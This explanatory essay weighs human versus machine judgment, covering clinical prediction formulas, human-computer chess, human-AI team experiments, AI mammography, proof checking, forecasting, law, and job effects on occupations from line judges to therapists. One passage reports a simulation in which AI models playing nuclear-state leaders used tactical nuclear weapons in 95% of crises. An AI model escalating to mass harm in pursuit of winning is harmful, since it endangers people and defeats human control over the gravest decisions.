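How long a protection lasts probably depends on the reason for it. If Illinois bars AI therapy because chatbots give dangerous advice, good trial results would weaken the case for the ban. But if a country leaves criminal verdicts to juries because citizens should be judged by other citizens, greater machine accuracy wouldn't weaken the case for juries. Most prescribing rules exist for safety, like the ban on AI therapy in this example. A 55-year-old physician may retire before those rules change, but a student starting medical school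 now has to plan for about 40 more years.

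## Whether machines judge better alone or together with people

Many laws that reserve decisions for people assume that involving a person makes those decisions safer. Natural and synthetic materials sometimes work better together. Manufacturers mix natural and synthetic rubber in truck tyres because each does something the other does badly, but dyers gained nothing by adding plant indigo to synthetic indigo. If judgment is like indigo, an expert working with a good enough machine will add nothing, or will make its decisions worse. Researchers can test this by comparing the person alone, the machine alone and the two together.

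### Formulas and clinicians

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method an expert thinks the case over, and in the statistical method a formula combines the facts. A parole board using the clinical method would read a prisoner's file and discuss it, while a clerk using the statistical method would add up points for age, past convictions and so on. Meehl found about 20 studies that had compared the two methods, and the experts almost never did better than the formulas.

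Grove and Meehl's 1996 review, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, covered 136 such studies. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the expert was clearly more accurate in 8. Four years later, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, estimated that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Even when the two are equally accurate, the formula is the better choice because it costs almost nothing to use.

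Most of these formulas were crude, but unlike people, they gave the same answer to the same file every time. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple formula to the diagnoses of each of 29 clinicians. The formula kept the clinician's general approach but left out the lapses, so it usually diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinician did, whereas synthetic polyisoprene never improved on tree rubber in this way.

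Meehl also described the best-known reason for keeping a person involved. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that the professor has just broken a leg. The observer should ignore the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are rare. This suggests using the formula for ordinary cases and letting a person overrule it in exceptional ones.

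But Meehl thought people would see broken legs where there were none. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found some evidence of this in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), a study of 15 firms that used a test to screen applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers could overrule the test, and the more often they did, the sooner the people they hired tended to leave.

Letting a person overrule a machine improves accuracy only if

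share of its mistakes corrected × its error rate > share of its correct answers spoiled × its accuracy

This condition gets harder to meet as the machine improves, because there are fewer mistakes for people to correct and more correct answers for them to spoil. The table shows how many correct answers people can spoil before they do more harm than good, assuming they catch half of the machine's mistakes.

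| Machine's accuracy | Correct answers people can afford to spoil |
|---|---|
| 73% | 18% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

A person working with a 99% accurate machine has to be almost sure it is wrong before overruling it. The broken-leg example is also weaker than it used to be, because a language model can read a note about the leg and allow for it. People now have this advantage mainly when they know something nobody has written down.

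### Human-computer teams in chess

Chess has the longest record of people and machines working together. After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov proposed a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. He tried it against Veselin Topalov in Spain in 1998, and they drew 3–3.

An online chess tournament in 2005 allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Some of their opponents were grandmasters rated about 1,000 points higher. The amateurs used three ordinary computers and four chess programs. They outlasted the powerful Hydra machines and won the final 2.5–1.5 against a 14-year-old grandmaster who had a strong human partner and computers. They must have been very good at using chess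 programs, which is a different skill from playing chess.

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a later engine, Stockfish 4, to grade play from 2005 to 2008. It compares 850 performances by teams of people and computers with 849 by computers alone. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move. But when the study ranked performances by the average size of the mistakes, the teams did slightly worse than the computers.

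By 2014, teams of people and chess engines had only a small advantage over engines playing alone. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reported on 96 games between the two. The teams won 24, lost 13 and drew 59. If the two sides were equally strong, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in ten. The teams had the white pieces in 20 of their 24 wins, and Nickel concluded that people helped mainly by exploiting an advantage from the opening. People also lost time operating the programs and sometimes entered the wrong move.

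The teams tied with one engine, which ran on unusually powerful computers. Each side won four games, and they drew 22. Against all the other engines, the teams won 20 games and lost nine, apparently by exploiting weaknesses that a better program on faster hardware didn't have.

An engine called Zor won a similar tournament in 2017, and the best human-computer team came third. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a participant known as Ozymandias compiled performance ratings after 20 rounds. Among entrants who had played nearly every round, Zor and another engine were narrowly ahead of three teams, with 13 rating points between first and fifth. At least 85% of Zor's games and of those three teams' games were draws. The labels showing who had used an engine alone were not fully reliable, but the ratings show no sign that a human partner helped.

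In games lasting a few hours, the human contribution stopped making a visible difference sometime between 2014 and 2017, nearly 20 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. It lasted a little longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the rules allow engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes beating the Russian correspondence champion in 2017 with a new twelfth move, which engines had missed because at first glance it seemed to lose a piece. Then engines began using neural networks to evaluate positions. When Edwards won the 32nd world championship, in a final that began in 2020, he had only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. The winner of the fifth championship had 12 more wins than losses.

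The next final ended in August 2025. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins, all resulting from the death of one of the players. Ten people shared the title. Because everyone could use engines, this final didn't test human-engine teams against engines playing alone. But if people still added much to the engines' play, better players would sometimes have beaten worse ones.

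Chess may exaggerate how completely the human contribution can disappear. Two perfect players would probably always draw, so once engines hardly ever lose, no human partner can improve their results. Few lawsuits or investments have a best possible result that is so easy to reach.

### Experiments with people and AI

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most work on current AI. They measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a gap of 5 points.

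On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The average hides two opposite patterns. Where people were better than the AI, the team beat both (g = 0.46), and where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments had people use the same kind of interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks, with these results:

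| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. People who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, for example, can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject. This is a problem for human oversight, because as AI improves, its overseers will be less able to tell when it is wrong.

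A newer analysis covers experiments with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search the literature and extract results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). This shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to test models that companies have since replaced.

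Trials with doctors fit the same pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises one by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Half of the physicians had access to GPT-4, an AI model from 2023. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it poor questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations.

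In a second trial by the same group, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about treatment but took longer. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that these physicians did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone. It also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors saw the AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. Both approaches improved diagnosis compared with ordinary reference sources, but again the doctors and AI together did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

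People make both mistakes in the overruling formula. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists saw wrong suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy in reading mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Even the most experienced were misled, though less than the others. In another experiment, recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and chose worse candidates than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. In a third, people gave too little weight to correct AI advice.

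*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) examines seven sets of clinical data and finds a "dominance trap" where AI performs very well. Working together can still help in those cases, but only if the person and the AI make different mistakes and the person can sense which of them is likely to be wrong. An expert and an AI that trained on the same textbooks may not help each other much.

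These results are most discouraging for systems in which the AI makes a recommendation and a person then decides the whole case again. More than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis worked this way. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the work did better than those that didn't, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other differences between the experiments could explain this.

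### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence for dividing the work comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A randomised trial of about 106,000 women compared this with a system in which AI first estimated the risk that each mammogram showed cancer. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms and two read those with the highest risk, with the AI's marks to guide them.

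Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026). Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. In the interim results, AI had cut reading work by 44%.

The percentage detected can overstate the benefit. Suppose screening finds 74 cancers and another 26 appear before the next appointment, which gives a detection rate of 74%. If a new method found ten extra cancers that grow too slowly to ever cause symptoms, the rate would rise to 84 out of 110, or 76%, but no one would be helped. A fall in the number of cancers that appear between screenings is better evidence of a benefit. That number was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

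People who expect coexistence can point out that radiologists remained in the process and made the decisions. But the trial had no group in which AI read the images alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added. If demand for screening stayed the same, a hospital could also use the 44% saving to hire fewer radiologists.

### Mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

In mathematics, people can trust a proof that a machine found alone, because another program can check it. Lean, the most widely used language for this, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. They found the proof on 18 October 2026 and had a Lean version the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific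 understanding* (2026).

A model that fails most of the time can still be useful if its answers are easy to check. Earlier that month, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Its model had attempted about 4,000, mostly from a single prompt, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it succeeded about 9% of the time. A doctor who was right that rarely would be no use to a patient, but a mathematician can work with such a model if a computer discards the failures.

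The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew the three papers because of a sign error. A complete Lean proof can't contain that kind of mistake.

People still contribute to some of this work. Between August and November 2026, searches with AI raised the record for the rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how rich its rational solutions are, from at least 29 to at least 32. According to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), the searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The human contribution was this method, which the machines could apply without Elkies checking each result.

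Checking a proof in Lean resembles testing indigo dye. A chemist could dissolve a sample in sulphuric acid and add permanganate until the blue disappeared. The amount of permanganate used showed how much indigotin the sample contained, whether it came from Bihar or a factory. The test was much cheaper than making the dye, and a suspicious buyer could repeat it. Buyers who can test a product this way have little reason to care who made it.

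A dyer could test one gram of well-mixed dye powder and learn about the whole barrel, because the powder is the same throughout. Decisions vary, so even if an AI system handles 99 insurance claims correctly, the hundredth may involve something the others didn't. The proof checker Lean avoids this problem by checking every proof in full, which is possible only because each proof contains everything needed to check it.

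An assay also measures only what the buyer has decided to pay for. A test for indigotin could not settle whether the planters were right about their dye's other ingredients. Similarly, Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but someone has to check that the statement is the one mathematicians meant and decide whether it was worth proving. For most judgments, people disagree about what the test should be or have to wait years for the result.

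### Forecasting, law and strategy

Forecasts eventually come true or don't, so people can check them, but slowly. The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, scored 0.081 on its ForecastBench test, while the best AI model scored 0.101. Lower scores are better because they mean the forecasts were closer to the outcomes, which count as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The institute projected that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from late 2025 to early 2028.

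It takes many questions to tell a good forecaster from a slightly worse one. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and one forecaster puts it at 80% and another at 70%. The better forecaster's expected Brier score is lower by 0.01, but luck typically shifts the gap by 0.08 on any one question. Both would need to answer about 250 questions like this before the difference was clearly more than luck. A company that makes one large acquisition a year could never collect that many results on its own directors.

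Forecasting also offers a better way of working together than having a person overrule a machine, which is to average the two. If their errors are independent and the model's average squared error is 1 while the person's is v, then

squared error of the average = (1 + v)/4

If a person and a model are equally accurate and their errors are uncorrelated, averaging their estimates halves the squared error. If the person's squared error is twice the model's, the average still has a quarter less error than the model alone. Beyond three times, a simple average is worse than the model alone. An organisation can keep some benefit by giving the person less weight, but when the person's squared error is nine times the model's, the best weight is only 10% and reduces the error by 10%. Human input could therefore keep improving estimates for a long time while the improvement becomes too small to be worth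 paying for.

People often disagree about the right answer in law. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran asked the AI model GPT-5 which state's law should apply to a car accident, a problem that 61 American federal judges had already faced in an experiment. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

Someone who wants judges to apply rules will think this a crushing defeat for the judges. But some of them may have bent the rule because they thought it would produce an unfair result, and Posner and Saran took seriously the idea that this flexibility is a strength. The experiment can measure how often judges depart from the law, but not how often they were right to. A team of judge and machine would face the same problem, since observers might disagree about whether the judge had corrected the machine or spoiled a good answer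 each time the judge overruled it.

Some legal work is easy to check. A clerk can find out in minutes whether a cited case exists, and courts have fined lawyers who filed citations that AI had invented. A law firm could therefore have AI do the research and a clerk quickly check its sources long before it let AI decide whether a client should settle, which is harder to check.

Strategy may be the hardest kind of judgment to check, because each decision changes the situation and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three AI models play the leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. This result is alarming, but a simulation can't show what would have followed in a real war, and some models may have treated the simulation as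 a game to win.

The case for keeping a person in charge of decisions in a nuclear crisis rests on who should have the right to take the risk. There have been too few such crises to provide evidence that a person improves the decisions. A government that wanted to know whether its president had improved on a machine's advice would have only one crisis to examine and could not rerun it.

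## What has happened so far in occupations built on judgment

Experiments compare the accuracy of people and machines, but employers also have to decide how many people to keep and what to pay them. Banks began making those choices about loan officers in the 1990s, and tennis tournaments have been making them about line judges since 2020. Some workers have kept their jobs after a machine took over the decisions they were hired to make.

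### Line judges and umpires

A tennis line judge's job was to call whether the ball was in or out. Wimbledon now uses more than 450 cameras to make those calls. Cyprus Mail (2025) reported that the tournament had cut its pool of about 300 line judges to 80 "match assistants", who help the chair umpire and step in if the system fails, but Wimbledon's *Officials cover more than 760 matches during The Championships* lists 64 match assistants, along with 36 review officials. Players can ask to see a replay, but they can't challenge the call. A former line judge told Wimbledon (2025) that the new job mainly involves opening the balls and helping the umpire with other duties on court.

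Electronic line calling was good enough to replace line judges some years before most tennis tournaments used it alone. The US Open and the Australian Open dropped line judges during the Covid-19 pandemic, when organisers wanted fewer people on court, and didn't bring them back. According to *No ELC at Roland Garros?*, electronic calling is now compulsory at all men's and women's tour events above the lowest tier.

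The French Open is the only one of the four major tournaments that still uses line judges. Its director, Amélie Mauresmo, told the Associated Press (2026) that electronic line calling was "not 100 percent reliable" on clay, a surface that changes with the weather. A ball also leaves a mark on clay, which the umpire can inspect. The tours have reached the opposite conclusion and require electronic calling on clay too. Mauresmo said players weren't pressing for a change, and left open what the tournament would do in 2027.

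The machines sometimes fail. In July 2025 an operator mistakenly switched off part of the system on Wimbledon's Centre Court, and the umpire had the players replay a point that one of them should have won. Reuters (2026) reported that a fault stopped play on every court at Wimbledon's qualifying event in June 2026. Such faults are a reason to keep a few people on standby, but Wimbledon has not responded by rehiring the other 200 or more.

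Major League Baseball has automated its calls less thoroughly. The umpire behind home plate still decides whether each pitch the batter lets go by was a ball or a strike, but in 2026 the league began letting players appeal those calls to an automated system. It chose this over having the system call every pitch, which it had tested in the minor leagues. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps a challenge if it succeeds, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026).

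Players made 10,557 challenges in the first season and won 5,686, or 54%, according to Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Players challenge only the calls they think are wrong, so this figure overstates how often umpires are wrong. An umpire rules on roughly 150 pitches a game, and tracking data from before the change suggested about 93% of those calls were right. At that rate, about ten calls a game are wrong, and players get two or three of them reversed. The league has chosen to let the rest stand, although its machine could correct them.

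One reason is that players and managers in the minor leagues preferred a challenge system to full automation. Deciding when to challenge has also become a new skill. Catchers won 59% of their challenges and batters 49%, and managers now coach players on it.

Major-league umpires have kept their jobs so far. Front Office Sports counts 76 who work full-time, earning about $300,000 a year on average. They would probably keep their jobs even if calling balls and strikes were fully automated, because someone still has to rule on tags and catches and settle arguments, whereas tennis line judges had no other duties.

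### Loan underwriters

In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy most ordinary American mortgages, introduced software that uses a borrower's credit score, income, debts and down payment to recommend whether to accept an application. Before then, an underwriter read the file and decided. For standard mortgages, car loans and credit cards, software now makes most of the decision. People still check documents, handle unusual applications and decide on many business loans.

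Three studies measured what lenders gained from the change. *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (Susan Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn, 2002) compared Freddie Mac's system with human underwriters on the same past loans. The underwriters would have accepted about half of the loans and the software nearly nine tenths, yet the software predicted defaults more accurately. Two of the three researchers worked for Freddie Mac, which had an interest in the result.

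*The Impact of Credit Scoring on Consumer Lending* (Liran Einav, Mark Jenkins and Jonathan Levin, 2013) examines a large car-finance company that adopted automated scoring. Profits rose by roughly $1,000 a loan. About half of the gain came from turning away risky borrowers and half from offering larger loans to safe ones. Profitability also became more similar across branches, which suggests that the score had replaced local knowledge that only some branches had.

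The most direct comparison of algorithms and people comes from *Rise of the Machines*, by Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams, which reports a randomised experiment at another car lender. Loans underwritten by the algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than loans underwritten by people. The algorithm's advantage was larger for complicated, risky loans, where one might expect experience to matter most.

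The software also contributed to the subprime mortgage crisis. *The Failure of Models that Predict Failure* (Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig, 2015) found that models fitted to earlier subprime mortgages underestimated later defaults. By then, lenders were selling most of their loans to investors, who looked only at the recorded numbers. So lenders stopped considering anything else they knew about a borrower, such as job security. As a result, a borrower with a given score was now riskier than before, even though the formula hadn't changed.

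The occupation is still large. The United States had about 265,000 loan officers and counsellors in 2000, 373,000 loan officers at the height of the housing boom in 2006, and roughly 300,000 in 2024. Median pay rose from about $41,000 in 2000 to $74,000 in 2024, almost no change after inflation. Interest rates and house prices affect these numbers too much for anyone to read the effect of software directly from them. Cheaper decisions also let lenders handle more applications, which created work for people who find customers and collect their paperwork.

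A loan officer today is closer to a salesperson than to a judge of credit. Software has displaced human judgment from most routine consumer lending, as synthetics displaced some natural materials, but the number of people employed in lending has held up. Economists could draw opposite lessons from this history, depending on whether they count jobs or the decisions people make.

### Translators

A growing share of translators' work is post-editing, which means correcting a first draft produced by machine translation. Nearly all the words come from the software, but the translator decides which are wrong and is blamed for a mistake in a contract or a drug leaflet.

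Agencies usually pay less per word for correcting machine translations, known as post-editing, than for translating. For example, a translator might earn 12 cents a word and translate 2,500 words a day, for a daily income of $300. If post-editing pays 6 cents a word and the same person can correct 4,000 words a day, daily income falls to $240, while the customer pays half as much for each word. Customers would have to order 60% more text to keep the same number of translators busy.

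The United States had about 51,000 interpreters and translators in 2008 and about 75,000 in 2024. But the official count combines the two groups, so growth among interpreters could hide a decline among translators. Interpreters work face to face in hospitals and courts and have been much less exposed to machines.

In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American local labour markets where people took up Google Translate at different rates. Each extra percentage point of use was associated with translator employment growth that was about 0.7 percentage points lower. They estimated that without the software, the country would have added some 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023. The estimate is rough because places that adopted the software quickly may have differed in other ways. It also mostly covers the years before chatbots.

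Later evidence is less systematic but points the same way. In a survey by Britain's Society of Authors in January 2024, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. People who had lost work were probably more likely to respond. At Davos in January 2026, Kristalina Georgieva said that the International Monetary Fund had gone from 200 translators and interpreters to 50 because of technology. The IMF may have sent some of their work to outside agencies, so fewer than 150 jobs may have disappeared overall.

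Literary translation may be becoming a niche for human translators. Readers of a novel often care about the translator's ear for the language, while few people want to know who translated a dishwasher manual. A publisher can also print the translator's name on a novel's cover.

### Radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was obvious that machines would read scans better than people could within five years, or perhaps ten. Doctors who began specialising that year finished in about 2021 and found hospitals competing to hire them.

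Deena Mousa (2025) reported in *Works in Progress* that American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and that radiologists' average income was $520,000, up 48% since 2015. After inflation, the rise in income was roughly 9%. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, which uses a lot of AI, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since Hinton's forecast, to more than 400.

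American regulators have cleared more than 1,000 AI products for radiology. Most do one narrow task, such as measuring a tumour, marking a suspicious spot, or flagging a possible stroke so that someone reads that scan first. A few go further. In 2022 a Lithuanian company, Oxipit, received European approval for a system that reports on chest X-rays by itself when it rates them as very likely to be normal. In most hospitals, though, a radiologist still reads each scan and signs the report.

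Hinton told The New York Times that his 2016 forecast had been about reading images, and that it had been wrong about timing but not direction. A study of three Vancouver hospitals found that radiologists spent about 36% of their time reading images and the rest on procedures, teaching, supervising scans and talking to other doctors. If software halved the reading time, it would free about 18% of their working week.

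Demand has grown enough to absorb savings of that size. Populations are ageing, scanners are faster, and doctors order more scans than they used to. Radiologists' high pay also reflects limits on how many doctors can train, which have nothing to do with AI. We can't infer from this what would happen if hospitals everywhere saved as much reading time as the Swedish mammography trial did and the number of scans stopped growing. But ten years of rapid improvement in AI wasn't enough to reduce employment in the occupation most often named as the first it would eliminate.

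### Programmers and junior office staff

AI now writes a lot of the code that programmers used to write. People decide what to build, break it into tasks, and judge whether the result is good enough to release. US statistics separate two jobs roughly along this line. Computer programmers mostly write code to someone else's design, while software developers also design the software. The Washington Post reported in March 2025 that the number of programmers had fallen by more than a quarter in two years, while the number of developers had hardly changed.

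The decline in the number of programmers is weaker evidence of AI's effect than it looks. The number had been falling since about 2000, as companies moved coding abroad and gave staff broader jobs with different titles. Technology firms also hired far too many people in 2021. Then interest rates rose, and from 2022 a change in tax law stopped American companies from deducting developers' salaries in the year they paid them.

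The best evidence on whether AI is adding to these pressures comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million American employees each month at firms that use ADP for payroll. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with June 2026.

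Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. If the exposed group had kept pace, it would have had 110 workers for every 100 it started with. It had 89, so the shortfall is

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%

The gap was 15% by the same measure in July 2025. But the number of workers aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Software developers followed this general pattern. The first version of the study found that the number of developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak by July 2025.

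Young workers' employment fell because firms hired fewer of them. People also left their jobs less often, and among the young this decline was at least as large in the exposed occupations as in the others. Base pay has not diverged. A person who already has one of these jobs may therefore notice very little, while someone leaving university finds fewer openings.

The researchers also used records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand Claude a whole task, but was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Interest rates and remote work don't easily explain this pattern, because they have little to do with how people use a chatbot.

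Critics have good reasons to doubt that AI accounts for the full 19%, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss most of them. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already moving apart at times before ChatGPT, especially in the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and includes only firms that survived the whole period.

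The most serious problem is that exposed jobs tend to need degrees, so a slump in hiring graduates for any reason would look like an effect of AI. The researchers found that the change in young workers' employment was about 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. When they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference halved to 9 points and became hard to distinguish from chance. This adjustment could also remove a real effect, because if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, the damage should appear in occupations with many graduates.

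Interest rates and taxes have become less convincing explanations over time. Rates peaked well before 2026, and Congress restored the tax deduction for domestic research salaries in July 2025, but the gap kept widening. The gap also remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

Other studies disagree about whether the change shows up in jobs or in wages. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found no effect on employment, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth where people use AI most. An average over everyone in an occupation could easily hide a fall in employment among the youngest, who make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. Oddly, the wage decline was largest for service workers and undetectable for top earners. Low-paid workers had received unusually large raises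 just after the pandemic, and the end of those raises might explain part of the slowdown. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, followed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and found essentially no change in earnings or hours in the two years after ChatGPT appeared.

The largest estimate of missing jobs, published in November 2026, comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US. They calculated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if earlier growth had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. As in the payroll study, employers had mostly cut jobs by not hiring rather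 than by laying people off.

The 1.5 million figure depends on extending the 2005–19 trend to 2026, which gives about 33.4 million jobs, compared with the actual 31.9 million. If something else had slowed white-collar job growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year after 2019, that would explain the whole gap. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on a trend, but it is measured from the end of a hiring boom. The researchers name higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring as possible causes.

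They found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. Across the whole economy, that share had barely changed. Fortune (2026) described a similar pattern in a study by the consultancy PwC. Companies that used AI most were adding staff faster than the others, but apparently with fewer beginners among the new recruits.

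These firms may be right that an experienced employee with AI needs fewer assistants. But juniors used to learn judgment by doing the simple work that AI now does. If every firm leaves the training to its competitors, all of them could be short of experienced staff in ten years. That shortage would raise the pay of the few juniors who were hired.

### Therapists

A therapist's judgment is hard to separate from the relationship with the client. AI has no formal authority over treatment in ordinary practice, and Illinois and Nevada prohibit it from making therapeutic decisions. Therapists use it mainly for notes, letters and other paperwork. In a 2025 survey by the American Psychological Association, 56% of psychologists said they had used AI in their work in the past year, up from 29% in 2024.

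Employment has kept growing. The United States had about 480,000 counsellors for mental health, addiction and behavioural problems in 2024, and official projections put growth at 17% over the following ten years, several times the average for all occupations. Their median pay was about $59,000, modest for a job that usually requires a master's degree. More people have sought treatment since the pandemic, and insurers now cover more of it, so this growth doesn't show that clients are choosing people over machines.

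Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that about one in eight had used a chatbot for advice when sad, angry or nervous. Among those aged 18 to 21, it was more than one in five. Some of them would otherwise have talked to a therapist, but many would have talked to a friend or to nobody. If chatbots mostly serve people who could never afford treatment, chatbot use may grow for years without taking clients from therapists. It might also lead some users to see a therapist.

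In a trial at Dartmouth College, Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave 106 of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder access to a therapy chatbot called Therabot, and put the others on a waiting list. After eight weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen by an average of 51% among Therabot users with that condition. Users also reported a bond with the program about as strong as patients usually report with a therapist. But some people improve while waiting for treatment, and staff monitored the chatbot's conversations. Because the trial had no group treated by human therapists, it can't show whether they would have done better.

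An hour with an American therapist often costs $100 or more, while the median offer for AI emotional support in the 2026 survey of spending on AI agents was $2 a month. Clients may not value AI's help, but a price that low could just as easily draw them away from therapists, and many chatbots are free. A fall in new clients per therapist, or in private therapists' fees, would be much better evidence that AI is drawing clients away than surveys or the total number of jobs.

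### How the occupations compare with the materials

In several of these occupations the answer for decisions differs from the answer for jobs, so the table gives them separately.

| Occupation | Who makes the decisions | Jobs and pay |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis line judges | Full displacement at most top events, with a niche at the French Open | Most posts gone |
| Baseball umpires | Coexistence, by the league's choice | Little change so far |
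| Loan underwriters | Near-full displacement in routine consumer loans, coexistence in business lending | Coexistence, with much of the work now in sales and paperwork |
| Translators | Coexistence, with literary work a possible niche | Fewer jobs than there would have been, and lower rates for correcting drafts |
| Radiologists | Coexistence | More jobs and higher pay |
| Programmers | Too early to say | Fewer openings for beginners |
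| Junior office staff | Too early to say | Fewer openings for beginners, for reasons still in dispute |
| Therapists | Too early to say | More jobs, with modest pay |
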